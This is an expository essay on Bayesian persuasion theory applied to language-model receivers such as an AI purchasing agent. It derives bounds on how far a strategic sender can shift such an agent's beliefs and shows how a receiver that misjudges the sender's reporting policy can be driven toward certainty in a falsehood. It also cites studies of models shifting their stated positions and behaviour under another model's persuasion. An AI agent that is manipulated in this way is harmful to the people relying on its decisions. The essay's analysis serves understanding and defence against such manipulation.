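# How far a strategic sender can shift an AI receiver's beliefs: theoretical limits

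## Sender, receiver and what it means to shift a belief

Information design is the branch of game theory that studies how one party, the sender, can influence another, the receiver, by choosing what the receiver gets to know before it acts. The sender cannot pay the receiver, threaten it or change its options, so information is its only means of influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the field its standard model and applied it to lobbyists, salespeople and others. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, describes the puzzle behind this literature as why a receiver would listen at all to a sender it knows is trying to change its behaviour.

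A language model can be the receiver when it reads a supplier's pitch or another model's argument and then recommends, approves or buys something. Information design gives exact limits on how far a sender with a stake in the outcome can shift such a receiver's beliefs, provided the receiver meets certain conditions.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is a language model. A supplier offers it a component that either meets the specification or does not. The agent cannot observe this fact, which is called the state. Before the supplier sends a message, the agent's prior probability that the component is sound is 20%. After receiving the message, the agent revises this to a posterior probability, then buys or declines. It gains from buying a sound component and loses from buying a defective one, so its payoff depends on both the action and the state. The supplier earns money whenever the agent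 buys.

The threshold belief is the posterior at which the receiver switches to the action the sender wants. If a bad purchase and a missed good one are equally harmful, a purchasing agent should buy once its posterior probability that the product is good reaches 50%. The threshold rises to 90% if a bad purchase is nine times as harmful. A supplier who cares only about the sale gains nothing by raising the posterior above the threshold.

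Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, apply the same model to a sender and a receiver that are both language models. In their setup, the sender first announces a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The state is then drawn at random, and the scheme produces a message. The receiver updates its beliefs and acts, and both sides receive their payoffs.

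### One update in odds form

Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a message is how much more probable the message is if a claim is true than if it is false, and the rule multiplies the odds by it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the supplier sends "passed our tests" for 90% of its sound components and 30% of its defective ones, and otherwise sends "failed". The likelihood ratio of "passed" is 90/30, or 3. The agent's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, about 43%. The likelihood ratio of "failed" is 10/70, or 1/7, which lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:28, a probability of a little over 3%.

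When messages are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A second "passed" from a laboratory with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the supplier's, brings the odds to 9:4, or a probability of 69%. A second copy of the supplier's report leaves the odds unchanged, because it would read the same as the first whether or not the component is sound, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

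The odds form also shows how strong a message has to be. To raise this agent's belief from 20% to 50%, the supplier needs a likelihood ratio of 4, and to raise it to 90%, a ratio of 36. If the agent started at 1%, the supplier would need a ratio of 99 to reach 50%.

### Three quantities that go by the name of influence

People use "influence" to mean at least three things: how far one message moves the posterior, how widely the posteriors spread over many encounters, and how much the receiver's behavior changes. The table gives all three for three invented suppliers. The agent buys when its posterior is 50% or above, and its prior is below that, so it never buys without a message. The spread is the standard deviation of the posterior across encounters.

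| Supplier's message | Prior | Chance of sending it if sound / if defective | Posterior after it | Spread of posteriors | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test report | 20% | 90% / 30% | 43% | 19 points | none |
| Rare certificate | 20% | 1% / 0.01% | 96% | 3.5 points | 1 in 480 encounters |
| Weak hint to a wavering agent | 49% | 55% / 50% | 51% | 2.5 points | 52 in 100 encounters |

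The ordinary report more than doubles the agent's probability but leads to no sales, while the weak hint barely changes the agent's belief and leads to the sale of a component in more than half of all encounters. A five-point cap on the shift from a single message would therefore block the harmless supplier and let the successful one through.

A cap on the spread fails differently, because it allows a rare certificate that barely changes the agent's beliefs on average but makes the agent nearly certain when it arrives. This hardly matters for routine purchases, but it is a serious problem if one wrong approval is enough to do the damage.

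A limit on how far a sender can change a receiver's actions also doesn't limit how far it can shift the receiver's beliefs. The agent that read the ordinary report bought nothing, but it now believes the component has a 43% chance of being sound. If its next task is to shortlist components with at least a 30% chance of being sound, the report will change what it does.

Little defines persuasion by the action because senders typically care about what the receiver does and have no direct preference over what it believes. This choice matters for the theory because a sender cannot raise a rational receiver's average belief but can often change the receiver's actions, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example.

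### What the receiver has to know about the sender

The figures of 90% and 30% describe the supplier's conduct, not the component. The agent cannot get them from the message, so it needs another source.

An old puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern (2014) analyse in *Updating Probabilities* shows how much depends on them. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a does not know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. The jailer, who never lies, names b. The chance that a survives seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2, since only a and c are left.

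Whether the jailer's statement that b will die changes a's chance of survival depends on what else the jailer might have said. If c is the survivor, the jailer had to name b. If a is the survivor, the jailer could have named either b or c, and named b with some probability q. The odds that a rather than c survives are then q to 1, so a's chance is q/(1 + q). The jailer makes the same true statement in every case, but a's chance is 1/3, as before, if the jailer chooses by tossing a coin, 1/2 if he names b whenever he can, and zero if he avoids naming b whenever he can.

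A receiver can learn more from hearing a statement than from knowing only that it is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that the receiver can ignore this difference exactly when the sender is equally likely to send the message in every state compatible with it. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds infrequently. For example, a supplier who runs ten tests and forwards only the one that went well violates it without lying.

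*On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) identifies the sender's power of commitment as the core difference between theories of persuasion. Under commitment, the sender fixes its signalling scheme, the rule for what it reports, before learning the state of the world. It cannot depart from the scheme, and the receiver knows what the scheme is. A drug company comes close to this when it registers a trial in advance and has to publish the outcome.

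Cheap talk consists of costless, unverifiable messages from a sender who has made no commitments. Much of what users type to a chatbot is cheap talk, including claims to be an expert. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how language-model agents respond to pressure from users, notes that such claims carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. A sender can withhold verifiable evidence, such as a signed certificate the receiver can check, but cannot fake it.

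All the classical limits assume that the receiver correctly understands how the sender chooses its messages. When the sender commits to a scheme for choosing them, the receiver sees that scheme. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) calls it crucial that the receiver knows the sender's policy, and also assumes that the receiver is rational and Bayesian. Without commitment, no scheme is announced, so theorists look for an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is best given the other's and the receiver's beliefs about the sender's strategy are correct.

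The result changes if the condition does not hold. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that only 5% of defective components get a "passed", when the true figure is still 30%. It then applies a likelihood ratio of 18 instead of 3, and a "passed" raises its belief that the component is sound from 20% to 82%. It buys in 42% of encounters, although fewer than half of the components it buys are sound. Its average posterior across all encounters is about 36%, so the supplier has raised its average belief by 16 points even though the agent followed Bayes's rule.

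In experiments with language models, the receiver does not automatically know the sender's policy. In the environment where Cheng and You train senders, the sender's prompt contains the actual state. The receiver gets the message, the prior, its own payoffs and its options, but not the sender's policy. It therefore has to make its own assumptions about how senders behave, and nothing in the design ensures that they are correct.

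### What a language model's belief can be

The example assumed that the purchasing agent assigns a probability of 20% to something, but if the agent is a language model, we need to explain what that means. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways in which researchers ascribe a degree of confidence to a model: they ask it for a number, they ask the same question many times and count the answers, or they read off the probability that the network gives to "True" as its next word. The last two both concern the distribution of the model's answers. Researchers could also infer confidence from what the model does later, such as whether it buys the component or which tool it calls.

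There are reasons to distrust all of these. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a network's built-in probabilities are for the next token (a fragment of text) and don't measure the strength of any belief. It then proposes deriving a credence from the probability that the model answers "yes". *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by its actual choices. Keeling and Street think it is a distinct possibility that models have degrees of confidence and that the usual techniques fail to track them.

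Later work has made part of this worry testable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a reported probability to count as a belief. The probability must summarize all the information the model has that is relevant to the decision, and the model's decisions must change with it. If the first requirement holds, an observer who has the reported probability should not predict the truth any better by also seeing the model's decision. In diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, seeing the decisions did improve predictions, so the models had relevant information that their reported probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

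In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, predicted the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set. Weaker models were less consistent, and their decision thresholds moved when the same choice was framed as a bet.

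A model's stated beliefs and behaviour may agree at one moment but shift differently under persuasion. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted more often than its stated position, at 37.8% against 27.2%. Both are 2025 models, and the questions concerned moral dilemmas and safety queries, which may have no factual answer to assign a probability to. Still, the result is a reason to measure behaviour separately when it matters. For factual questions put to a capable model, the stated probability is a reasonable working measure of belief.

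A message changes the text on which a network's output depends but leaves the weights unchanged. Smolin and Wilder accordingly separate the model, meaning the weights, from an instance, meaning the weights together with the text in the context window. They had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the instance had followed. The receiver in information design corresponds to the instance. Its prior is the probability it would give before the sender's message enters the context, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards.

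*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) interprets a conversation as Bayesian evidence for such a receiver. On this account, the network learns latent concepts in pretraining, and a prompt supports a concept to the extent that the concept makes the prompt's text probable. If this is right, the receiver's likelihood ratios come from its training text and may not match how a particular sender chooses its words.

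*BED-LLM* (2025) cautions against assuming that a model "updates" its beliefs on text placed in its context window. Genuine conditioning requires a joint distribution over facts and messages, but placing text in context guarantees only that the output depends on it somehow. The resulting beliefs are often inconsistent with what the model has already observed. Models still respond to how a fact reaches them. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) found that in 13 of 15 configurations the same sentence moved stated probabilities more when the prompt presented it as something learned than as something "someone said".

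The remaining questions are what limits how far a sender can shift a receiver's beliefs when it chooses the best possible messages, and which receivers' beliefs are hard to shift even then.

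## Limits that follow from Bayes's rule alone

A supplier that controls its own test reports can make the purchasing agent more confident in some encounters only by making it less confident in others. Take the ordinary test report again, with a prior of 20%. "Passed" arrives in 42% of encounters and takes the agent to 3/7. "Failed" arrives in the other 58% and takes it to 1/29. The average posterior is

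0.42 × 3/7 + 0.58 × 1/29 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

which is the prior again.

Whatever the error rates of the messages, a Bayesian receiver's posteriors average to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of its message. By Bayes's rule, the posterior after a message is the probability that the claim is true and the message arrives, divided by the probability that the message arrives. Multiplying the posterior by the probability of the message therefore gives the probability that the claim is true and the message arrives. Adding these products over all possible messages gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior.

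They also proved the converse: a sender that can commit to a signalling scheme can produce any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors. Suppose the supplier wants the agent to end up at either 60% or 10%. The average has to be 20%, so the agent can reach 60% in only a fifth of encounters. By Bayes's rule, the supplier must send the favourable message for 60% of sound components and 10% of defective ones. That message has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds that a component is sound from 1:4 to 6:4, or 60%. Bayes's rule therefore restricts the posteriors only through their average, and every limit below follows from that fact.

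### The chance of reaching a given belief

Let p be the prior and q some higher belief, such as the threshold belief. Suppose the posterior is q or higher in a share s of encounters. These encounters contribute at least s × q to the average posterior, and the rest cannot contribute less than zero. The average is p, so s × q is at most p:

chance of reaching q or higher ≤ p/q

An agent that starts with 20% credence in a claim can reach 50% in at most 40% of encounters, because under Bayes's rule its average credence after hearing the sender must equal its starting credence. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average.

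A sender meets the limit only if the receiver's belief is exactly q when the sender succeeds and zero when it fails. With the ordinary test report, the supplier raises the agent's belief that the component is sound to 3/7 in 42% of cases, slightly below the limit of 46.7%, because an agent that reads "failed" still gives the component a 3.4% chance of being sound.

A sender that never delivers very bad news can raise the receiver's belief to a given level less often. If the belief cannot fall below some floor f, subtracting f from every belief and repeating the argument limits the chance of reaching q to (p − f)/(q − f). A supplier whose worst report leaves the agent's belief at 10% can raise it to 50% in at most a quarter of encounters, compared with 40% without the floor. De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, prove the same correction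 for a broad class of random processes, including a Bayesian's belief over many updates.

### When the claim is false

The p/q bound counts true and false claims together, but someone worried about manipulation mostly wants to know how often the supplier can persuade the agent to accept a defective component.

The answer depends on the average likelihood ratio among defective components, for which the claim is false. Multiplying each message's ratio by its probability if the claim is false gives its probability if the claim is true. These probabilities add up to 1, or to less if the sender has messages it can send only when the claim is true, so the average is at most 1. For the ordinary report, it is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1.

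Moving a receiver from p to q takes a likelihood ratio equal to the odds at q divided by the odds at p. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach a value k at most 1/k of the time, so

chance of reaching q or higher if the claim is false ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q]

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains a likelihood ratio as the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at fair odds. A sender pushing a false claim can sometimes produce a large likelihood ratio in its favor, but on average the ratio is no more than one, just as the gambler on average ends with no more than the starting unit.

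| Prior | Belief to reach | Highest chance overall | Highest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 42.9% (3/7) |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 90% | 22.2% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

The top row uses the numbers from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict and can reach both limits by committing to the right investigation. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. Half of those convicted are innocent, the largest share possible when the judge convicts at a 50% or higher probability of guilt. Across all encounters in which a receiver's belief in a claim reaches q or higher, the claim is false in at most a fraction 1 − q of them.

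As the table shows, with a prior of 20%, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowers the overall limit from 40% to 22.2%. The whole reduction comes from false claims, where the limit falls by a factor of nine. A sender with a true claim and good enough evidence can still succeed every time.

The same arithmetic applies when a sender tries to talk the receiver out of something true. If the receiver assigns 99% probability to a true statement, the chance that a sender lowers that probability to 10% or less is at most 0.11%.

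### Conversations the sender can end when it likes

A supplier that can keep sending test results until the agent is convinced looks much more dangerous than one that sends a single message. Statisticians have long known of a similar practice. A researcher who checks for a statistically significant result after every batch of data, and stops on finding one, will eventually find one even if there is no effect. Ramdas and colleagues trace discussion of this fallacy to the 1940s and credit Anscombe (1954) with its best-known name, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

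Further tests cannot shift the expected belief of a Bayesian receiver that sees every result. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next message, so Bayes plausibility holds at every step: the receiver's expected next belief equals its current one. The sequence of beliefs is therefore a martingale. For example, suppose a receiver assigns probability 3/7 to a claim after one "passed" result. If a second, independent test also passes, which the receiver expects with probability 39/70, its belief rises to 9/13. Otherwise, it falls to 3/31. Weighted by their probabilities, these two beliefs average to 3/7.

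Suppose we freeze the receiver's belief when it first reaches q. Its expected next value still equals its current value, because a frozen belief doesn't change, so its average after any number of messages is still p. The argument for p/q therefore applies to the frozen belief as it did to a single posterior. If the real belief ever reaches q, the frozen one stays at q or higher, so the chance that the receiver ever reaches q is at most p/q, however long the conversation lasts.

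The bound on false claims also holds over a whole conversation, because the accumulated likelihood ratio is a martingale when the claim is false. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a three-line proof for the posterior odds, which are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. By Ville's inequality (1939), a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a chance of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this as Markov's inequality extended to hold at all times at once. If k is the likelihood ratio the sender needs, the sender has at most a 1/k chance of reaching it at any point in the conversation.

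Both bounds apply to the highest belief the receiver would ever reach if the conversation went on forever, so they hold however the sender chooses when to stop. Even a supplier that could foresee all its future test results could not do better than the bounds allow.

The supplier still gains from choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it repeats its test, with the same 90% and 30% pass rates and independent errors, until the agent is 50% confident that the component is sound and buys it. A single test never led to a purchase. With unlimited tests, every sound component eventually reaches 50%, as do about 11% of defective ones, so the agent buys in 29% of encounters. Bayes's rule limits purchases to 25% of defective components and 40% of encounters overall.

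The supplier falls short of these limits because each test result changes the likelihood ratio by a large factor. Most of its successes with a defective component come from two passes in a row, which give a likelihood ratio of 9 when 4 would have been enough. De la Peña and colleagues turn Ville's inequality into an exact equation by including what the sender leaves unused, which consists of this overshoot, any predictable decline in the ratio, and the value left in conversations that never reach the target. A supplier that ran weaker tests more often would overshoot less and could come closer to 25%.

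### Foregone conclusions

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) whether a Bayesian could design an experiment certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. Ordinarily this is impossible, because the average posterior must equal the prior, and it would be higher if every possible outcome raised the probability.

The exceptions depend on whether probabilities satisfy countable additivity. Under this assumption, if infinitely many events can be listed one by one and no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some founders of Bayesian theory, including de Finetti and Savage, required this only for finitely many events. A "merely finitely additive" probability meets this weaker requirement but not countable additivity.

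The limit can fail if the agent's probabilities are finitely additive but not countably additive. In this example, the supplier sends the agent a whole number. If the component is sound, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the component is defective, the agent considers all whole numbers equally likely, so each has probability zero even though some number is sure to arrive. Countable additivity would rule this out. Whichever number arrives, it had a positive probability of coming from a sound component and zero probability of coming from a defective one, so the agent always goes from 20% confidence that the component is sound to certainty.

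*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure over endless streams of data. It starts from a theorem Doob published in 1953. Under countable additivity, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to eventually becoming certain of the truth about any hypothesis that the full stream of data would settle. A sender's messages may never settle the hypothesis, and endless uninformative reports leave the agent at 20%. Some streams may lead the Bayesian to certainty in a falsehood, but it assigns them a total probability of zero. Without countable additivity, their total probability can be positive. The paper discusses an example by Elga, about whether the long-run share of ones in a binary sequence is 0.9, in which the probability of ending up certain of a falsehood is 1.

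Some philosophers had recommended such probabilities as modest, because an agent that holds them admits in advance that its learning may fail. Gong and colleagues reply that this admission doesn't change anything the agent does. An agent that is certain of a falsehood can't distinguish this from being certain of a truth, so it acts the same way in both cases. The objection applies well beyond finite additivity, since a receiver that says at the outset that it might be deceived, but then updates exactly as it would have anyway, is no harder to deceive.

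The exception matters little for language models, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context window can receive only finitely many different conversations. In that case, the proofs of the two bounds require only finite additivity.

### How much a belief can move in total

A sender may also want to keep a receiver's belief moving up and down. The p/q bound does little to limit this movement, but the martingale property does limit it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty at a belief π as π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

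The expected next belief equals the present belief π, so the expected squared change in belief is the expected square of the next belief minus π². The expected fall in π(1 − π) equals this quantity, because the linear terms cancel. Summing over the steps extends this equality to a conversation of any length.

Uncertainty starts at p(1 − p) and cannot go below zero, so expected total movement is at most p(1 − p), however many messages the sender has. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her belief starts at 25%. If the tosses are heads then tails, her belief goes from 25% to 50% to zero, a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, her belief falls straight to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average over the four possible outcomes is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

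For the purchasing agent, whose prior is 20%, the variance of the posterior is capped at 0.16, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 40 percentage points. The ordinary test report produces a standard deviation of 19 points, which corresponds to a little under a quarter of the maximum variance.

Movement can exceed the cap in a particular conversation, but rarely by much. By Markov's inequality, a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07 with a finer proof, and suspect from numerical work that the true cutoff is near 1.31. Each swing between 10% and 90% adds 0.64 to the total. A receiver that starts at 50% and lets a sender swing it between those two beliefs four times is therefore almost certainly misunderstanding the messages or not updating by Bayes's rule.

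The cap on movement depends on squaring the changes in belief. The sum of the sizes of the changes would have no cap, since a Bayesian's belief can take any number of tiny steps up and down. Squaring also means that a large shift made in small steps can add very little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins an election by getting through every day of the campaign without a gaffe. If the chance of winning is 50% and the campaign is long, an observer's belief climbs steadily to 100% in half of all cases, with almost no squared movement. Such a climb is consistent with Bayesian updating, provided each step carried a small risk of a collapse that didn't occur. The p/q limit therefore still applies when a sender shifts beliefs gradually.

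People don't quite meet this standard. Augenblick and Rabin found that the beliefs of more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, while in a large sports betting market the two amounts were close to equal. *Martingale Score* (2025) and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) test language models using the martingale property.

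### Whose expectation the bounds describe

All of these limits concern frequencies. Even under a bound of 0.11%, a particular receiver may rationally go from 1% to 90% on a false claim. The bound also offers little protection if the sender can try many times. A sender that puts a false claim to 10,000 receivers, each with a prior of 1%, can expect to bring up to 11 of them to 90%. The same holds for a sender that tries 10,000 different false claims on one receiver and needs only a few to succeed.

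The bounds also hold in expectation under the receiver's own beliefs, so they describe actual outcomes only as far as those beliefs are correct. An error in the prior has a limited effect. Suppose 60% of a supplier's components are sound, but the agent's prior is 20%. The agent's belief that a component is sound can then reach 50% in up to 70% of encounters, above the 40% that p/q allows. But the chance that a defective component produces this belief is still at most 25%, because the proof of the false-claim bound used only the likelihood ratios.

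Errors about how the sender produces its messages are worse. The agent that put the pass rate of defective components at 5% instead of 30% became 82% confident that a component was sound after seeing "passed". Under the false-claim bound, a defective component should produce that much confidence at most 5.6% of the time, but it does so 30% of the time. Among defective components, the likelihood ratio the agent uses averages about 5.5, while a correct one would average 1. The overall bound also fails, since the agent reaches 82% confidence in 42% of encounters and the limit is 24%.

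Repeated tests can lead such an agent to a foregone conclusion even with ordinary probabilities. The agent multiplies its odds that a component is sound by 18 after each pass and divides them by 9.5 after each failure. If a supplier's defective components pass more than about 44% of their tests, and the agent never revises its assumption that they pass only 5%, the passes outweigh the failures in the long run. The agent's belief that a defective component is sound then approaches certainty, even though the supplier reports every test result truthfully.

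## The best a sender can do with commitment

The purchasing agent became nearly certain of a falsehood because it had misjudged its supplier. A receiver that knows the sender's signalling scheme exactly cannot make that mistake, but a sender that can commit to a scheme may still get what it wants most of the time, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does.

The judge must convict or acquit a defendant whom she thinks guilty with probability 30%. Her payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so her threshold belief is 50%. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He shares her prior and decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The investigation is his signalling scheme, and his legal duty to report the full outcome commits him to it.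 Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation for American prosecutors, who must disclose material evidence favouring the accused because of the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. To get more convictions, the prosecutor needs an investigation that also incriminates some innocent people. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the judge's probability of guilt is

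0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which is at least 50% as long as x is no more than 3/7. The prosecutor therefore chooses 3/7.

| Result | Chance if guilty / if innocent | Share of all cases | Posterior probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 1 / 3/7 | 60% | 50% | Convict |
| Exonerating | 0 / 4/7 | 40% | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of the time even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. No investigation could produce a higher conviction rate, because 60% is the p/q limit.

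The judge reaches the correct verdict in 70% of cases, convicting the 30% of defendants who are guilty and acquitting the 40% whom the investigation clears. She would be right equally often if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, but her mistakes would then all be acquittals of guilty people instead of convictions of innocent people.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this scheme hold much more widely. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, it is certain that action is right. If the judge sometimes acquitted guilty defendants, the prosecutor could incriminate them too, which would make the incriminating result both more frequent and more convincing. Second, when the receiver does what the sender wants, it is only just willing to. If the judge were more than 50% sure of guilt when she convicted, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more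 innocent people without losing a conviction.

### Concavification

With only two actions, a little algebra is enough to find the best scheme. Concavification works for more complicated cases. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, trace the method to work by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns on repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

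The first step is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The payoff at each belief is what the sender gets from the action the receiver would take with that belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 for beliefs of 50% or more.

If a scheme leads to two posteriors, each corresponds to a point on the graph. The posteriors average to the prior, and the sender's expected payoff is the average of the two points' heights with the same weights, so it equals the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. The sender wants the line that is highest at the prior. Plotting that greatest height for every prior gives the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff graph, called the concave envelope. The prosecutor's envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of zero to 1 at a belief of 50%, then stays flat. Its height at the prior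 of 30% is 0.6.

The points where the line meets the payoff graph are the posteriors the sender should aim for, here 0 and 50%. Their weights must average them to the prior, so the judge reaches 50% in 60% of cases. The scheme itself then follows from Bayes's rule:

chance of a message in a state = posterior of the state × frequency of the message / prior of the state

For innocent defendants and the incriminating result, this gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or 3/7.

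To see what the method adds, suppose a purchasing agent can decline, buy a trial batch or place a full order. If the component is sound, the agent gains 6 from a trial batch and 7 from a full order. If it is defective, the agent loses 4 on a trial batch and 8 on a full order. The agent therefore declines when it puts the probability that the component is sound below 40%, buys a trial batch between 40% and 80%, and places a full order from 80% up. Its prior is 20%.

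If the supplier earns 1 from a trial batch and 3 from a full order, the envelope is a straight line from zero to the full order at 80%, passing above the trial batch. The supplier should therefore aim for beliefs of 0 and 80%. It then gets a full order in a quarter of encounters and earns 0.75 on average. Aiming for trial batches would get it one in half of encounters, for an average of 0.5. If a full order earns only 1.5, aiming for full orders averages just 0.375, so the supplier does better to aim for beliefs of 0 and 40%, and it never sells a full order.

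Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can replace each message with a recommendation of the action that message would lead to, and the receiver will still follow the recommendation. Three messages are therefore enough for a receiver with three options. The sender also has no reason to reveal more after any of them, because its payoff at each posterior it aims for already lies on the envelope.

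The envelope also limits the payoff of senders that cannot commit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that no communication protocol gives a sender a higher equilibrium payoff than persuasion with commitment does.

### When persuasion gains nothing

The sender gains from persuasion only if the envelope is above the sender's payoff at the prior. If the agent would already place the supplier's preferred order, the two are equal, and more information could only put the sale at risk.

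They also coincide at every prior if the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief. Suppose a supplier earns the same amount on each unit an agent buys, and the agent buys more units the more confident it is. If the number of units is proportional to the agent's belief, every scheme earns the supplier the same on average, because the average belief is fixed. If orders rise quickly at first and then level off, the supplier does best by staying silent. The prosecutor's power comes from the jump in the judge's behaviour at 50%. With finitely many actions some jump is unavoidable, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender then gains whenever the receiver strictly prefers its default action at the prior and there is some information the sender would want to share. They add that the gain can become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

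Their lobbying example has no jumps. A politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the socially best one. A lobbyist wants the policy to be a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target above 1. The lobbyist does best by commissioning a study that reveals everything if it puts more than half the weight on the socially best policy, and no study if it puts less than half. This choice doesn't depend on how extreme the target is, because the target's average effect on the lobbyist's payoff is the same under every study.

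This prediction fits poorly with the common observation that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if such studies do benefit the lobbyists, then probably either the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyists cannot commit to leaving the results alone, or the payoffs differ from those in the example.

When a receiver acts only if her belief reaches a threshold q, and her prior p is below it, the best scheme raises the sender's success rate from zero to p/q. The gain grows in proportion to the prior, then drops to zero once the prior reaches the threshold. For example, a judge who convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, and whose prior is 49%, convicts 98% of defendants under the best scheme and none without it. With a prior of 50%, she would convict everyone without any persuasion.

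Raising the threshold reduces the number of convictions and improves the evidence. The table keeps the prior at 30%.

| Judge's threshold | Innocent defendants incriminated | All defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 14.3% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30.3% | 99.7% |

A prosecutor who faces a stricter judge has to run a more discriminating investigation, so a judge whose preferences are closer to the prosecutor's gets worse information. This is an example of Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding that closer alignment can reduce communication.

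Such examples are hard to generalize. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, identify which changes in a sender's payoff lead it to choose a more informative scheme. They also prove that no general conclusion is possible for changes in the prior, outside trivial cases.

### When the receiver is indifferent

At exactly 50%, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The example, like most of the literature, assumes that she convicts. If she acquitted instead, the scheme would produce no convictions.

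In this case the prosecutor can fix this by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people. If he aims for a posterior of 51%, the judge convicts 58.8% of defendants, and if he aims for 50.1%, she convicts 59.9%. He cannot reach 60%, but he can get as close as he likes.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, change the example so that this remedy fails. The judge can now sentence a convicted defendant to life in prison or to death, and is indifferent between them. The prosecutor, who considers the death penalty immoral, gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence. The prior probability of guilt is 25%. If the judge breaks ties in his favour, he can get 0.5 with an investigation that leads her to convict half of all defendants. If she breaks ties against him, the same investigation gives him −0.5, so his best option is to reveal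 nothing and get 0. Stronger evidence doesn't help, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences however sure she is of guilt.

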